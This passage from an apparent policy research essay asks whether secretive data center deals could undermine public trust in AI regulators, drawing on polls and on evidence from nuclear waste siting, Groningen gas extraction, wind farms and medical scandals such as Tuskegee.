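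The two accounts have different implications for AI oversight. If opponents distrust only the companies, an agency that polices those companies might benefit from that distrust. If they distrust government as well, as Third Way's participants did, they may expect the agency to side with the companies.

### Whether dislike of AI comes first

A person who already dislikes AI may oppose a data center for that reason, and then decide that the process was dishonest and the officials corrupt. The NDA gave her evidence to cite but didn't change her mind. She would also distrust an AI regulator, so a survey would find that people who complain about secrecy trust AI oversight less, even if secrecy had no effect on them.

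Research on GM food gives this explanation some support. *Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) used three sets of British data to compare two models. In one, trust in the regulator makes people accept GM food. In the other, people's general feeling for or against GM food shapes both their acceptance of it and their trust in its regulator. The second model fit the data better, so trust seemed to reflect what people already thought of GM food rather than determine it.

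Some polling evidence that people's feelings about AI come before their feelings about data centers is weaker than it appears. In February 2026, the polling firm Echelon Insights asked 1,002 registered voters whether they would support a data center in their community, and then whether learning that it trained AI models would make them more or less likely to support it. Davis, in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, reports that support fell from 49% to 24% among Republicans and from 23% to 13% among Democrats. The lower figures appear to be the share who said they would be more likely to support the project. A Republican supporter who doesn't care whether a data center trains AI would count toward the 49% but not the 24%, so the drop doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

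The best evidence that dislike of AI doesn't drive everything comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys in 2026. Between the two surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 percentage points, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, which is not a statistically significant change. Growing dislike of AI therefore can't explain the growing opposition, although some people may have learned only during those months that the buildings were for AI.

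Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center at nearly the same rate, 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users. This suggests that people's opinion of AI doesn't by itself determine their opinion of data centers.

Both processes probably operate, because dislike of AI can change how people interpret an NDA without making the NDA irrelevant. In the worked example, someone who dislikes technology companies may assume that honest councils rarely sign NDAs with them, and so lose more trust than her neighbor does from the same news. She is also more likely to follow the story and hear about the NDA. Researchers who simply compared residents who knew about an NDA with residents who didn't would therefore overstate how much distrust it caused.

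The Annenberg surveys also suggest that the siting fights may not have changed public demand for AI regulation. In both rounds, about two thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, even though opposition to data centers rose sharply between the rounds. Trust in a future regulator could still have fallen, because the question measures only demand for regulation.

Another poll suggests that distrust has not yet led voters to see AI rules as worthless. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. When offered a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it. With AI safety guardrails attached, 38% wanted to keep it out and 47% would allow it. Voters who expected the rules to be a sham would have had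 little reason to change their answer. However, the survey did not test how much people would trust a particular agency to enforce the rules.

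## Evidence from nuclear, gas and wind projects

Public bodies that test AI models are too new for anyone to know how a secret data center deal will affect people's opinion of them ten or twenty years later. Nuclear power and gas extraction have much longer histories, and in both industries governments kept important facts from the public for decades and then asked people to accept new regulators, safety measures or waste sites. But the secrecy often hid serious damage, so it is hard to tell whether the secrecy or the damage made people lose trust in officials. Wind farms do less harm, so they are a better test of secrecy alone, though researchers have mostly asked neighbors about the wind farm and not about later regulation.

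### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the nuclear weapons program, which the army had run in secret during the war. A 1954 law also made the AEC responsible for both promoting the civilian nuclear industry and regulating its safety, which gave it a motive to play down any hazard it found.

The nuclear weapons program hid a great deal from the public, including the unprecedented amounts of radiation that its plant at Hanford, Washington, released in the 1940s and 1950s. The public was only just learning of these releases when Slovic, Flynn and Layman tried to explain why Americans distrusted the government's plans for nuclear waste, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (1991). James Watkins, secretary of the Department of Energy, which had inherited the weapons plants, eventually acknowledged excessive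 secrecy about health and safety data, dissembling about the effects of above-ground weapons tests, and a poor record of consulting the people affected. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Earning Public Trust and Confidence* (1993), written by a task force that Watkins set up, describes these admissions.

The AEC's first attempt to find a permanent disposal site for high-level waste failed in Lyons, Kansas. In 1970 the commission tentatively chose an abandoned salt mine there. State geologists objected that it knew too little about the site, and they were right. Old oil and gas wells ran through the salt, and a company mining nearby had pumped water underground and lost track of it. The AEC gave up on Lyons in 1972. The failure probably harmed the commission's reputation for competence as much as its reputation for honesty. More than twenty years later, the task force wrote that the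 name Lyons still resonated with people who had followed the waste program.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over weapons, research and waste. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, though many of its staff came from the AEC. The split offers a rough test of trust spillover. If people judge a new regulator on its own merits, they should have come to trust the NRC more than the department.

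### Yucca Mountain

In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to compare several possible nuclear waste sites. A host state could object to the final choice, but Congress could override it. The search went badly, and politicians and residents in 17 states tried hard to obstruct the effort to find a second site in another region. In 1987 Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada.

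Nevadans knew about the Yucca Mountain decision, which was not secret in the way Project Blue was, but they complained that they could do nothing about it. According to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force, the Department of Energy consulted few outsiders before making many critical choices about the site and the design, and public comments rarely changed anything. Yucca Mountain is therefore better evidence about excluding people from decisions than about hiding decisions from them, although people there also knew how much the department had hidden elsewhere.

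Slovic and colleagues report a 1989 telephone survey of more than 2,500 people in Nevada, in Southern California and across the country. In the national sample, 68% disagreed that the department could be trusted to disclose accidents or serious problems promptly and fully. In Nevada, 69% said they would vote against the nuclear waste repository and 14% said they would vote for it. Almost three quarters of Nevadans surveyed wanted the state to keep fighting it even if that meant turning down federal benefits. By March 1991, the share who would vote against it had risen to 80%.

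Seventeen years after the split, people did not trust the NRC much more than the department it was supposed to check. When researchers asked Nevadans whom they trusted to do what was right about Yucca Mountain, the department, the NRC and Congress came last, and trust in both the department and the NRC fell between 1989 and 1991. The task force also found that trust in the NRC did not seem much higher than trust in the department.

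This is the best evidence for spillover in the nuclear case, but there are other explanations. By 1991 the NRC had its own record, including the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant it had licensed. The task force also reports that many people couldn't imagine the NRC rejecting Yucca Mountain after the government had spent so much there, with no other site in reserve. That doubt is sensible and has nothing to do with secrecy. An AI regulator could face the same doubt if a developer has spent billions of dollars on a model before asking for approval.

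Nevadans' trust in their governor and state legislature rose strongly over the same two years, while both were fighting the project, so distrust didn't spread to government in general. Residents who feel betrayed by one public body may therefore trust another more if it takes their side.

Distrust spread easily within the Department of Energy. Managers of the repository program and managers of the cleanup program each told the task force that mistakes in other programs had undone their own efforts to build trust. Critics of one site cited failures at another, but nobody, including the department's own officials, cited successes at one site as a reason to trust the department elsewhere. This is what the asymmetry principle predicts. However, the evidence is testimony rather than measurement, and the programs shared a name and leadership, unlike a county board and an AI regulator.

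Distrust had mixed effects on what people would accept later. In 1992 Wyoming's governor stopped a county from continuing to study whether to host a temporary storage site, writing that he was "absolutely unpersuaded that Wyoming can rely on the assurances" of the federal government. Distrust also led to stricter regulation. Congress wrote detailed requirements into law because few people trusted the department to choose a site objectively, and the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency issued rules to limit the department's discretion. Demand for regulation was therefore high even though people had little faith in one of the main regulators.

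### Secrecy and dread

Fear of radiation probably explains more of the opposition to Yucca Mountain than secrecy does. Slovic and colleagues asked 3,334 people for their first thoughts about an underground nuclear waste repository and collected exactly 10,000 answers. About 17% were words like "dangerous" or "toxic", and another 8% concerned death and sickness. Only 32 answers criticized the decision-makers or the process. Some vaguer words, such as "stupid", may also have expressed distrust, and a first thought about a repository is not the same as a reason to oppose it. Still, an open and honest department would have faced most of that dread too. Kasperson (2011) told Congress that the negative image of nuclear waste is one reason trust in its managers is so hard to regain.

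The task force's own survey links confidence in the department more directly to perceived honesty. Respondents represented organizations that dealt with the department, such as state agencies, environmental groups and companies. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, confidence in the department had a correlation of 0.68 with believing that it "tells the whole truth" and 0.60 with believing that it provides information. The correlation with thinking that politics influenced it too much was only 0.23. These figures can't show whether honesty produces confidence, because people who already like an agency tend to believe what it tells them.

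The same survey found that trust had recovered somewhat. Nearly three quarters of respondents thought the department deserved at least as much confidence as it had four years earlier. The largest gains were among people who dealt only with the cleanup of weapons sites, while environmental groups trusted the department even less than before. In the 1980s, lawsuits and new laws had forced the department to let outside regulators into the weapons sites. That openness may have helped, but so may the cleanup itself, which brings money to a community and makes it safer, whereas a repository brings waste.

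The weapons plants kept the harm they caused secret, so nobody can separate the effect of the secrecy on public trust from the effect of the harm. Slovic and colleagues put the cost of cleaning up the contamination at more than $150 billion. Few data centers are likely to hide anything comparable, so an NDA about a data center should damage trust much less.

The nuclear case also involves more closely connected institutions than the AI claim does. The NRC had to license the repository that the department wanted to build, so Nevadans were judging two federal bodies involved in one project. A county board and a body that tests AI models have no such connection, so distrust of the first should carry over less to the second, unless people blame the companies. Google and Meta build both data centers and AI models, so a resident who distrusts one of them after a siting fight can doubt its safety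 claims without extending that distrust to another institution.

The government never built the repository. Congress overrode Nevada's objection in 2002, and the department applied for a license in 2008. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress soon stopped funding the project. Federal law still names Yucca Mountain as the only candidate, but the spent fuel remains in storage, mostly at the power plants that produced it. Slovic and colleagues had recommended roughly this arrangement. The government has since moved toward asking for volunteers, and in January 2026 the department invited states to express interest in hosting "nuclear lifecycle innovation campuses", which could include waste disposal.

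### Towns that could say no

People don't always refuse a project from a distrusted agency, at least when they asked for it and expect to gain. In the early 1970s, almost all the political and business leaders of Carlsbad, New Mexico, wanted a nuclear waste repository because the local potash industry was in steep decline. They campaigned for it, and the Department of Energy built the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant there for waste from weapons production. It opened in 1999. New Mexico sometimes quarreled with the department, but the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force noted that relations never became as bad as in Nevada. The people who bore the risk also got most of the benefits, and Congress had promised $20 million a year for 15 years once shipments began.

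Finland and Sweden gave towns more formal power. Under Finnish law, a municipality can veto a nuclear waste repository on its territory. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20–7 to accept one, and parliament approved it the following year. Posiva, a company owned by Finland's nuclear power producers, has built the repository, and it applied for an operating license in 2021. Finland is ahead of every other country in disposing of spent fuel from power plants.

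In Sweden, the power companies' nuclear waste firm, SKB, at first looked for municipalities willing to let it study their bedrock. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, turned SKB down in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. It later chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, whose council agreed in 2020. The national government approved the project in 2022, and construction began in January 2025. Swedish law allows the government to override a municipality's refusal in exceptional cases, so the Swedish veto is slightly weaker than the Finnish one.

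| Site | Could the host refuse? | Earlier ties to the industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | The state could object, but Congress could override it | Next to a nuclear weapons test site; no nuclear power plant in the state | No construction license |
| Carlsbad, New Mexico | No formal veto, but local leaders asked for the project | A mining town with no nuclear plant | Open since 1999, for weapons waste only |
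| Eurajoki, Finland | Yes | Already had a nuclear power plant | Repository built |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Yes, except in rare cases | Already had a nuclear power plant | Under construction |

The Nordic towns differ from Nevada in several ways besides having the right to refuse, so that right may not be what made people accept the waste. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear plants, which produced some of the waste locally, and many residents had worked in the industry or knew someone who did. Nevada had no nuclear power plant, and in the 1989 survey that Slovic and colleagues report, 76% of Americans thought that a state that produces no high-level waste shouldn't have to take it. Posiva and SKB also had no history of contaminating land around weapons plants, and Finns and Swedes trust their governments more than Americans do.

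The veto also works partly by selecting willing towns. After Storuman and Malå said no, SKB went elsewhere and eventually found a town that said yes, Östhammar. A veto may only help a developer find people who didn't mind in the first place, so Östhammar's acceptance doesn't show that a veto changes anyone's mind. That is still useful, because a town that agreed to a project has less reason to feel cheated by it.

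The comparison supports the link between exclusion and unfairness better than it supports the later links, since none of these events shows whether a veto raised trust in other institutions. For a data center, the closest equivalent to a veto is a rezoning vote held while officials can still refuse, like those in Montour County, Pennsylvania. Developers who fear that openness will kill their projects might be reassured by Sweden, where SKB lost two sites and still got its repository. A data center should be easier to build elsewhere than a repository, because it doesn't need a particular kind of bedrock.

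### Groningen

Gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen, which lies above one of the world's largest gas fields, is the clearest case of government secrecy followed by serious harm. The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen obtained more than 630,000 digital documents and held 69 public hearings. Its report, *Groningers before Gas* (2023), concluded that the state and the oil companies had systematically ignored residents' interests for sixty years.

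In 1963 the Dutch state went into partnership with the predecessors of Shell and ExxonMobil, whose joint company, NAM, extracted the gas. The oil companies didn't want other countries to learn how large the Dutch state's share was, because those countries might ask for the same. The partners therefore chose a legal form that didn't require them to publish annual reports. That year the municipality above the field complained, "The top dogs do not say much." The partnership agreement became public only in 2018, after a resident found it in the National Archives.

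The secrecy mattered because gas extraction caused earthquakes. A local geographer, Meent van der Sluis, blamed extraction for a 1986 quake near the town of Assen. A NAM spokesman called the idea "a fairy tale", and the company did not accept the connection until 1993. In August 2012 the strongest quake so far, at magnitude 3.6, struck near the village of Huizinge. Thousands of people a year began to report damage, and by the end of 2022 the total number of reports had passed 267,000.

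The mining regulator, State Supervision of Mines, recognized the danger after the Huizinge earthquake. In January 2013 it advised the government to cut gas production as much and as quickly as realistically possible. The minister of economic affairs ordered more studies instead, and production reached record levels that year. His civil servants knew the country could manage with 20 billion cubic meters less gas a year without risking its supply, but they hadn't told him. Parliament didn't know either, so it debated gas production without the most important figure. The government began reducing production in 2014, and in 2018 it decided to end it completely.

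Researchers surveyed residents within 48 hours of another strong quake, at Zeerijp in January 2018. The psychologist Katherine Stroebe reported that trust in the responsible authorities, including the national government, had "hit rock bottom", according to the University of Groningen's *Vertrouwen en veiligheid in bevingsgebied verder weg dan ooit* (2018). In another University of Groningen survey, residents rated NAM the least honest of the parties involved, followed by the national government.

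The University of Groningen's *Groningers merken te weinig van aanpak aardbevingsproblematiek* (2018) reports that residents had very little confidence in the government's measures to protect them from earthquakes caused by gas extraction, largely because they did not trust its motives. *Social impacts of earthquakes caused by gas extraction* concludes that the lack of trust made efforts to reduce the harm less effective. Of the evidence from nuclear, gas and wind projects, this comes closest to showing that distrust leads people to reject later safety rules. But it does not show distrust spreading to other institutions, because residents doubted the same government that had let the extraction continue.

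Some of the doubt was also justified. By early 2023, workers had finished only about 30% of the reinforcement needed on more than 27,000 buildings. Faith in the government was still falling years after it had promised to stop the extraction, partly for new reasons. DutchNews' *People living in Groningen have less faith in government* (2022) quotes Stroebe blaming slow repairs and a stream of new rules and procedures.

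The effect on trust in the regulator is less clear. The committee of inquiry praised the regulator's work after Huizinge but found that it had lacked the expertise to recognize the danger after a similar quake in 2006. The committee also found that the ministry of economic affairs' close ties to the gas companies made the regulator's job harder. A representative of the oil companies' trade association sat in on the job interview of the man chosen to head the regulator in 2014. When the new head later went to brief the minister on a study, he was amazed to find NAM, Shell and ExxonMobil there too. The inquiry did not measure whether residents trusted the regulator more because it had warned the government, or less because the government could ignore it. That would be the most useful thing to know for AI oversight, since a body that tests models may also have to give advice that ministers don't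 want.

The order of events helps a little to separate the effects of secrecy from those of harm. The partnership was secret for almost fifty years, and most residents were not especially angry, though they knew that officials told them little. A residents' campaign group formed only in 2009, after many quakes. Secrecy alone apparently did not cause the crisis of trust, which came when people had cracked walls and remembered that the company had called the explanation for the quakes a fairy tale. Residents might have been nearly as angry if the partnership had published its accounts every year but still denied that it caused earthquakes.

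A data center deal shares some features with the Groningen gas case. Officials and a company share an interest in the revenue, sign a confidential agreement and reassure residents about harm that only they can assess. But data centers rarely crack the walls of people's homes, and a county board is less central to people's lives than the national government. In Groningen, the state was also a partner, policymaker and regulator. The closest parallel would be a national government that invested in an AI company, promoted its data centers and judged the safety of its models.

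### Wind and solar farms

Neighbors of wind farms tend to think the planning was fair if the developer was open with them. *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects* (Firestone et al., 2018) used a 2016 national survey of about 1,700 Americans living within five miles of a wind turbine. Residents rated the planning process as fairer if they thought that the developer had been open and transparent, that they had a say, or that the community could influence the outcome. The developer's openness had the largest effect. People who thought the developer was open, or that the community had influence, also had more positive attitudes toward the turbines.

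This supports the link from concealment to perceived unfairness in a setting without contaminated land or earthquakes. Most people in the survey were content with their local turbines, and fewer than one in ten had a negative view of them. But the same people rated both the developer's openness and the fairness of the process after construction. Someone who enjoys the view or receives payments may remember the developer as more open than a neighbor kept awake by the noise does. The survey also left out places where opponents had stopped the project. Hankinson's experiments on wind turbines avoid this memory problem because they assigned the process at random, and they also found an effect on perceived fairness.

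Interviews with 19 residents near two wind farms in Nova Scotia, Canada, fit the same pattern. In *Community Perceptions of Trust, Procedural Justice, and Project Support*, residents who trusted the people in charge tended to find the planning process fair and support the project, while those who distrusted them tended to find it unfair and oppose it. The interviews can't show whether residents' trust or their views of the process and project came first.

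As with data centers, a private developer of a wind farm usually approaches landowners and then needs local approval. But a wind farm's neighbors don't later have to rely on a national body's judgment that the technology is safe, so these studies provide little evidence on whether distrust from the siting process spreads to a regulator.

*Public participation, institutional trust, and distributive justice in wind and solar projects* (Miguel, Robaina and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 300 residents of six Portuguese municipalities, two with wind farms, two with solar farms and two with neither. The survey asked about trust in particular institutions, including the national energy regulator. The paper concludes that trust and meaningful participation matter far more to people than formal procedures do, though the evidence for this is much weaker than its summary suggests. If the conclusion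 is right, a county could publish every document the law requires for a data center and still fail to reassure residents.

The finding about formal procedures comes from comparing people who knew that their local project had gone through an environmental impact assessment with people who didn't. About 38% of those who didn't know expected wind power to have negative impacts, compared with 39% of those who knew. But knowing that an assessment exists is a poor measure of openness, because it doesn't show whether anyone could read or influence the document. The statistical model meant to test the point had only two usable observations. The favorable results for participation come from tables covering 32 people or fewer, and the models showed no significant effect.

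The questionnaire offered distrust as one of the reasons for paying nothing, which appears to explain why all 41 people who said they had no confidence in the bodies carrying out the projects were unwilling to pay anything toward them. It is more useful to compare the reasons people gave. Fifty-four said they couldn't afford to pay, 41 cited distrust, and another 23 doubted that the plans would succeed.

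Among the institutions Miguel and colleagues tested, only trust in environmental associations had a significant effect. Trust in the energy regulator, local government or central government had no significant effect. The paper is unclear about what these models predicted. Its methods section describes the outcome as how involved people wanted various groups to be, but its results section describes it as how fairly people thought the benefits were shared. Either way, the survey gives no sign that people's trust in a national regulator affected how they judged projects near their homes. The claim about AI oversight depends on the reverse effect, that a badly handled local project changes people's trust in the regulator, which the survey didn't measure.

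## Evidence from public health programs

Medical scandals allow better comparisons than the wind and solar surveys, which questioned residents only once. A deception became public on a known date, or a harmful program reached some villages and not others, so researchers can compare people who had a strong reason to lose trust with similar people who had a weaker one. Health records also show what people did afterward, such as whether they saw a doctor or had a child vaccinated, while most research on siting disputes relies on what people say.

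These cases involve injury, force or deception about people's own bodies, which is far worse than hiding a land deal. They are most useful for finding out how far distrust can spread and how long it can last when an institution behaves very badly.

### The Tuskegee disclosure

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 600 poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, roughly two thirds of whom had syphilis. Doctors told the men they had "bad blood" and let them think they were being treated. The doctors withheld penicillin, which became the standard treatment in the mid-1940s, and discouraged the men from seeing other doctors. The Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, and it ended that year. By then most of the victims had died. The study had been kept secret from its subjects and the public, although the Public Health Service had reported on it in medical journals for decades.

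In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2016; later version in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018), Alsan and Wanamaker asked whether news of the Tuskegee study kept other Black men away from doctors. They reasoned that the news would affect people more if they resembled the victims, who were Black, male, mostly poor and from Alabama. They focused on people aged 45 to 74, because regular doctor visits at those ages can catch chronic disease early.

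Because much else changed around 1972, Alsan and Wanamaker subtracted the change among white men from the change among Black men living at the same distance from Tuskegee. They then checked whether the remaining difference was greater closer to the town. Economists call this a triple difference. Suppose, for illustration, that after 1972 Black men near Tuskegee made 1.0 fewer doctor visits a year and white men there made 0.5 more, so the gap between them widened by 1.5 visits. Far from Tuskegee, Black men made 0.4 more visits and white men 0.5 more, so the gap widened by only 0.1. The triple difference is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 visits. It removes the effects of anything that affected all men near Tuskegee, and of anything that affected Black men equally across the country. In the actual analysis, Alsan and Wanamaker used distance as a continuous measure rather than two groups, and they also repeated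 the analysis with Black women in place of white men.

The estimated effects were large. For Black men living about 680 kilometers closer to Tuskegee (one standard deviation), contacts with a doctor outside the hospital fell by 1.29 a year relative to white men and by 0.97 relative to Black women, or 20% to 30% from the level before the news. Hospital admissions fell by 12% to 17%, but the men spent more nights in the hospital, possibly because they had waited until they were sicker.

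Deaths from chronic disease rose by 5% to 9% for each standard deviation of closeness, or about 810 kilometers in the mortality data. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years. In 1980, white men of that age could expect to live 3.9 years longer than Black men, so the disclosure would account for about 35% of the gap.

Several checks support the idea that mistrust was the reason. Black men closer to Tuskegee did not cut back on seeing dentists, and the pattern did not appear in deaths from violence. Black men who had served in the military, and so had more experience of doctors as young adults, reacted less than those who had not served. In a 1998 national survey, Black men closer to Tuskegee were also more likely to distrust doctors' judgment. One standard deviation of closeness raised the chance of distrust by 9 percentage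 points compared with white men and 12 points compared with Black women. But the survey first asked about doctors in 1998, so nobody knows whether this pattern existed before 1972.

### Doubts about the Tuskegee result

The physician Aaron Carroll raises several objections in The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016). The biggest is that the effect appeared in Black men but not in Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker suggest that women identified less with the male victims and had come to know doctors through childbirth. Carroll replies that a woman can give birth in a hospital and still distrust it enough to avoid later screening, and he finds it hard to believe that Black men and women didn't share their fears with each other.

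Geography is another problem, because the places closest to Tuskegee include most of the Deep South. Alsan and Wanamaker tested for this by measuring distance from each of the other 49 states. Distance from Tuskegee had a larger estimated effect on doctor visits than distance from 92% of those states, slightly short of the 95% needed to meet the usual 5% standard. When they used only southerners, the effect on visits was about as large but no longer statistically significant, while the effect on deaths grew slightly. They also left Los Angeles and San Francisco out of the distance analysis. Most of the West's Black population lived in those cities, where distance from Tuskegee did not seem to measure exposure well.

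Carroll also suspects that visits fell partly because doctors and hospitals turned Black men away. Alsan and Wanamaker's best answer is that Black women at the same distance, who would have met many of the same barriers, showed no such decline. Black Americans' access to care was also improving in those years as hospitals desegregated and public insurance expanded. Neither point rules out a barrier that affected only Black men.

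The harshest criticism comes from the economist Robert Kaestner, who reanalyzed the data in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (Econ Journal Watch, 2024). He concludes that Alsan and Wanamaker's study rested on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that it gives no credible evidence that Tuskegee raised Black men's mortality. The journal invited Alsan and Wanamaker to respond. Kaestner's conclusion is about deaths, and he considers it plausible that the experiment caused mistrust.

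The effect on life expectancy is the least reliable result because it depends on the most steps: the news had to make men distrust doctors, the distrust had to keep them away, and the missed visits had to kill some of them within 15 years. Only the effect on trust and willingness to see a doctor is relevant to AI oversight. That effect probably exists, since it appears in two separate surveys, but its size is uncertain.

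Other researchers doubt that people's mistrust has much to do with Tuskegee itself. In 2005, Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist reported that Black and white people in Baltimore knew similar amounts about the Tuskegee study, and that knowing about it did not predict mistrust of medical care. Alsan and Wanamaker note that critics have faulted the survey's methods. The historian Susan Reverby, a leading expert on Tuskegee, told Carroll that people often use "Tuskegee" as a metaphor for structural racism. If she is right, people who mention it may be describing how their own doctors treat them.

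*Determinants of Vaccine Hesitancy among African American and Black Individuals* reviewed 14 studies of COVID-19 vaccination, 12 of which mentioned historical abuse as a reason for mistrust. Participants brought up Tuskegee, but the reasons people give in interviews are not necessarily what changed their minds. Similarly, when residents cite an NDA as a reason for mistrust, the NDA may not be what caused it.

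*The lasting impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (Hou, Jiao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared COVID-19 vaccination across US counties. Counties with many Black residents started with lower vaccination rates and gradually caught up, but more slowly near Tuskegee. Hou and colleagues attribute the slower pace to lingering mistrust from the Tuskegee study. But they also found lower vaccination near Tuskegee regardless of a county's racial makeup. White Alabamians had little reason to fear a repeat of Tuskegee, so something else about the region, such as its politics, was keeping vaccination down, and it may have slowed vaccination among Black residents too.

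### Secrecy without injury, and injury without secrecy

The Tuskegee doctors lied to their patients and also let them die, so the case can't show how people would have reacted to the lie alone. Cases from Central Africa, Pakistan and the Philippines involve different amounts of secrecy and harm.

French colonial medical campaigns in Central Africa caused severe harm with hardly any secrecy. Between 1921 and 1956, colonial governments sent medical teams to fight sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by tsetse flies. The teams forced villagers, often at gunpoint, to accept examinations and injections of drugs with severe and sometimes fatal side effects. In *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, Lowes and Montero (2021) digitized 30 years of archival records to find out where the teams went in five countries, then compared more heavily visited areas with less visited ones.

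In areas with greater exposure to the campaigns, fewer children today are vaccinated, and more people refuse a free blood test from survey workers. The blood test is a particularly good measure of trust because people have to decide on the spot whether to let a stranger take their blood, whereas answering a question about trusting doctors doesn't commit them to anything.

The teams went where sleeping sickness was worst, and those places may have been poorer or less healthy to begin with. To deal with this problem, Lowes and Montero also used differences in how well the soil suits cassava compared with older crops. Cassava growing helped sleeping sickness spread, so the soil predicts where the teams went. This method works only if soil suited to cassava has no other lasting effect on how people feel about medicine, which is hard to prove.

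They also found that World Bank health projects were less successful in areas with more exposure to the campaigns, while projects in other sectors were not. If those areas were just harder to work in, because of bad roads or weak local government, road and school projects should have been less successful too. Project ratings depend on many things besides local cooperation, but to explain this pattern, those things would have to affect only health projects.

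Villagers in Central Africa knew what officials were doing to them, so the study is evidence about the lasting effects of force, injury and being given no choice. It can't show that secrecy has the same effects.

The Pakistani case is closer to secrecy alone. In 2011, while searching for Osama bin Laden, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the city of Abbottabad. The CIA hoped to get DNA from people in the compound where it thought bin Laden was hiding. The press exposed the ruse in July 2011, about two months after US forces killed him. The vaccine was real, and the scandal was about the drive's hidden purpose. The Pakistani Taliban then used the story in a propaganda campaign against vaccines and vaccinators.

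Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (*In Vaccines We Trust?*, 2022) compared vaccination rates among children young enough for the news to affect their vaccinations with rates among slightly older children. They then checked whether the difference was greater in districts with more support for Islamist parties, where they expected parents to be more receptive to the Taliban's message. For each standard deviation of Islamist support, vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20%. If 70% of children would otherwise have had a vaccine, a fall of that size would leave between 56% and 62% vaccinated.

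The ruse and the propaganda happened at almost the same time, so the study measures their joint effect. The Taliban had opposed vaccination campaigns before, but the ruse gave it a true story to use against them. Threats and attacks against vaccination workers could also have kept vaccines from parents who wanted them. Because the method compares districts, it would miss any loss of trust that was the same everywhere in Pakistan.

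Even so, this is the best of the health cases for judging what concealment can do. The CIA's vaccine was not killing children, yet many parents refused unrelated vaccines. The case also suggests that the damage from a secret depends on who publicizes it and what they claim it proves. A county's NDA may do little harm to trust if it gets little attention, and more if a campaign presents it as typical of how technology companies treat the public.

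In 2016 the Philippine government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first approved vaccine against dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. More than 800,000 children had received it by November 2017, when its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. The risk to any one child was small, but parents were terrified, and politicians held angry hearings about who was to blame.

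*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2019) compared national surveys from 2015 and 2018. The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%. Strong agreement that vaccines are safe fell from 82% to 21%, and strong agreement that they are effective fell from 82% to 22%.

These are the most dramatic figures of any health case, but they come from the study with the weakest design. It has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the Dengvaxia affair from the effects of other events in those three years. The figures also count only people who strongly agreed, so someone who moved from "strongly agree" to "tend to agree" would add to the fall while still thinking vaccines are safe. Many people blamed the scare for a serious measles outbreak in 2019, but measles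 vaccination had been falling before the scare.

Trust collapsed in the Philippines after a company disclosed the vaccine's risk, so the case may not fit the view that secrecy is the main problem. But the disclosure came after hundreds of thousands of children had received the vaccine, and some doctors had warned about the risk before the program began. Parents may have been reacting to the danger, the government's haste, or the suspicion that somebody had known earlier. The surveys don't distinguish among these reasons.

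| Case | What people didn't know | Physical harm | What happened afterward | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee | That doctors were withholding treatment | Deaths from syphilis | Older Black men nearer Tuskegee saw doctors less | Other differences between the Deep South and elsewhere |
| Central Africa | Little, since the force was open | Severe and sometimes fatal side effects | Fewer vaccinations and more refused blood tests | The teams did not choose places at random |
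| Pakistan | The drive's real purpose | No known injuries from the vaccine | Fewer children vaccinated in more Islamist districts | The Taliban's propaganda came at the same time |
| Philippines | A risk to children who had never had dengue | A small risk of severe dengue | Far fewer people strongly confident in vaccines | No comparison group |

### How far the distrust spread

In these cases, distrust spread to people and organizations that had done nothing wrong. The doctors whom Black men avoided in Georgia or Tennessee had no part in the Tuskegee study. In Central Africa, the colonial governments are gone, and the vaccinators and project managers who meet resistance today work for independent states or international bodies. Pakistani parents turned away their own country's health workers because of what a foreign spy agency had done. These cases are much stronger evidence of trust spillover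 than anything from nuclear power.

But the distrust mostly stayed within medicine. Lowes and Montero's 2018 working paper describes the mistrust they found as specific to the medical sector, and the World Bank comparison supports this. Black men near Tuskegee kept going to the dentist. The 1998 survey result also held after Alsan and Wanamaker controlled for how much each person trusted others in general, so those men were not simply more suspicious of everyone.

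People seem to have drawn conclusions about an activity more than about an institution. A parent in Pakistan who heard about the ruse learned that a stranger offering a vaccine might be working for someone else. That lesson applied to any vaccinator but had no obvious bearing on the people who ran the schools or the post office. However, none of these studies looked closely at trust in courts, tax offices or regulators of other industries, so they could have missed a weaker effect on trust in government in general.

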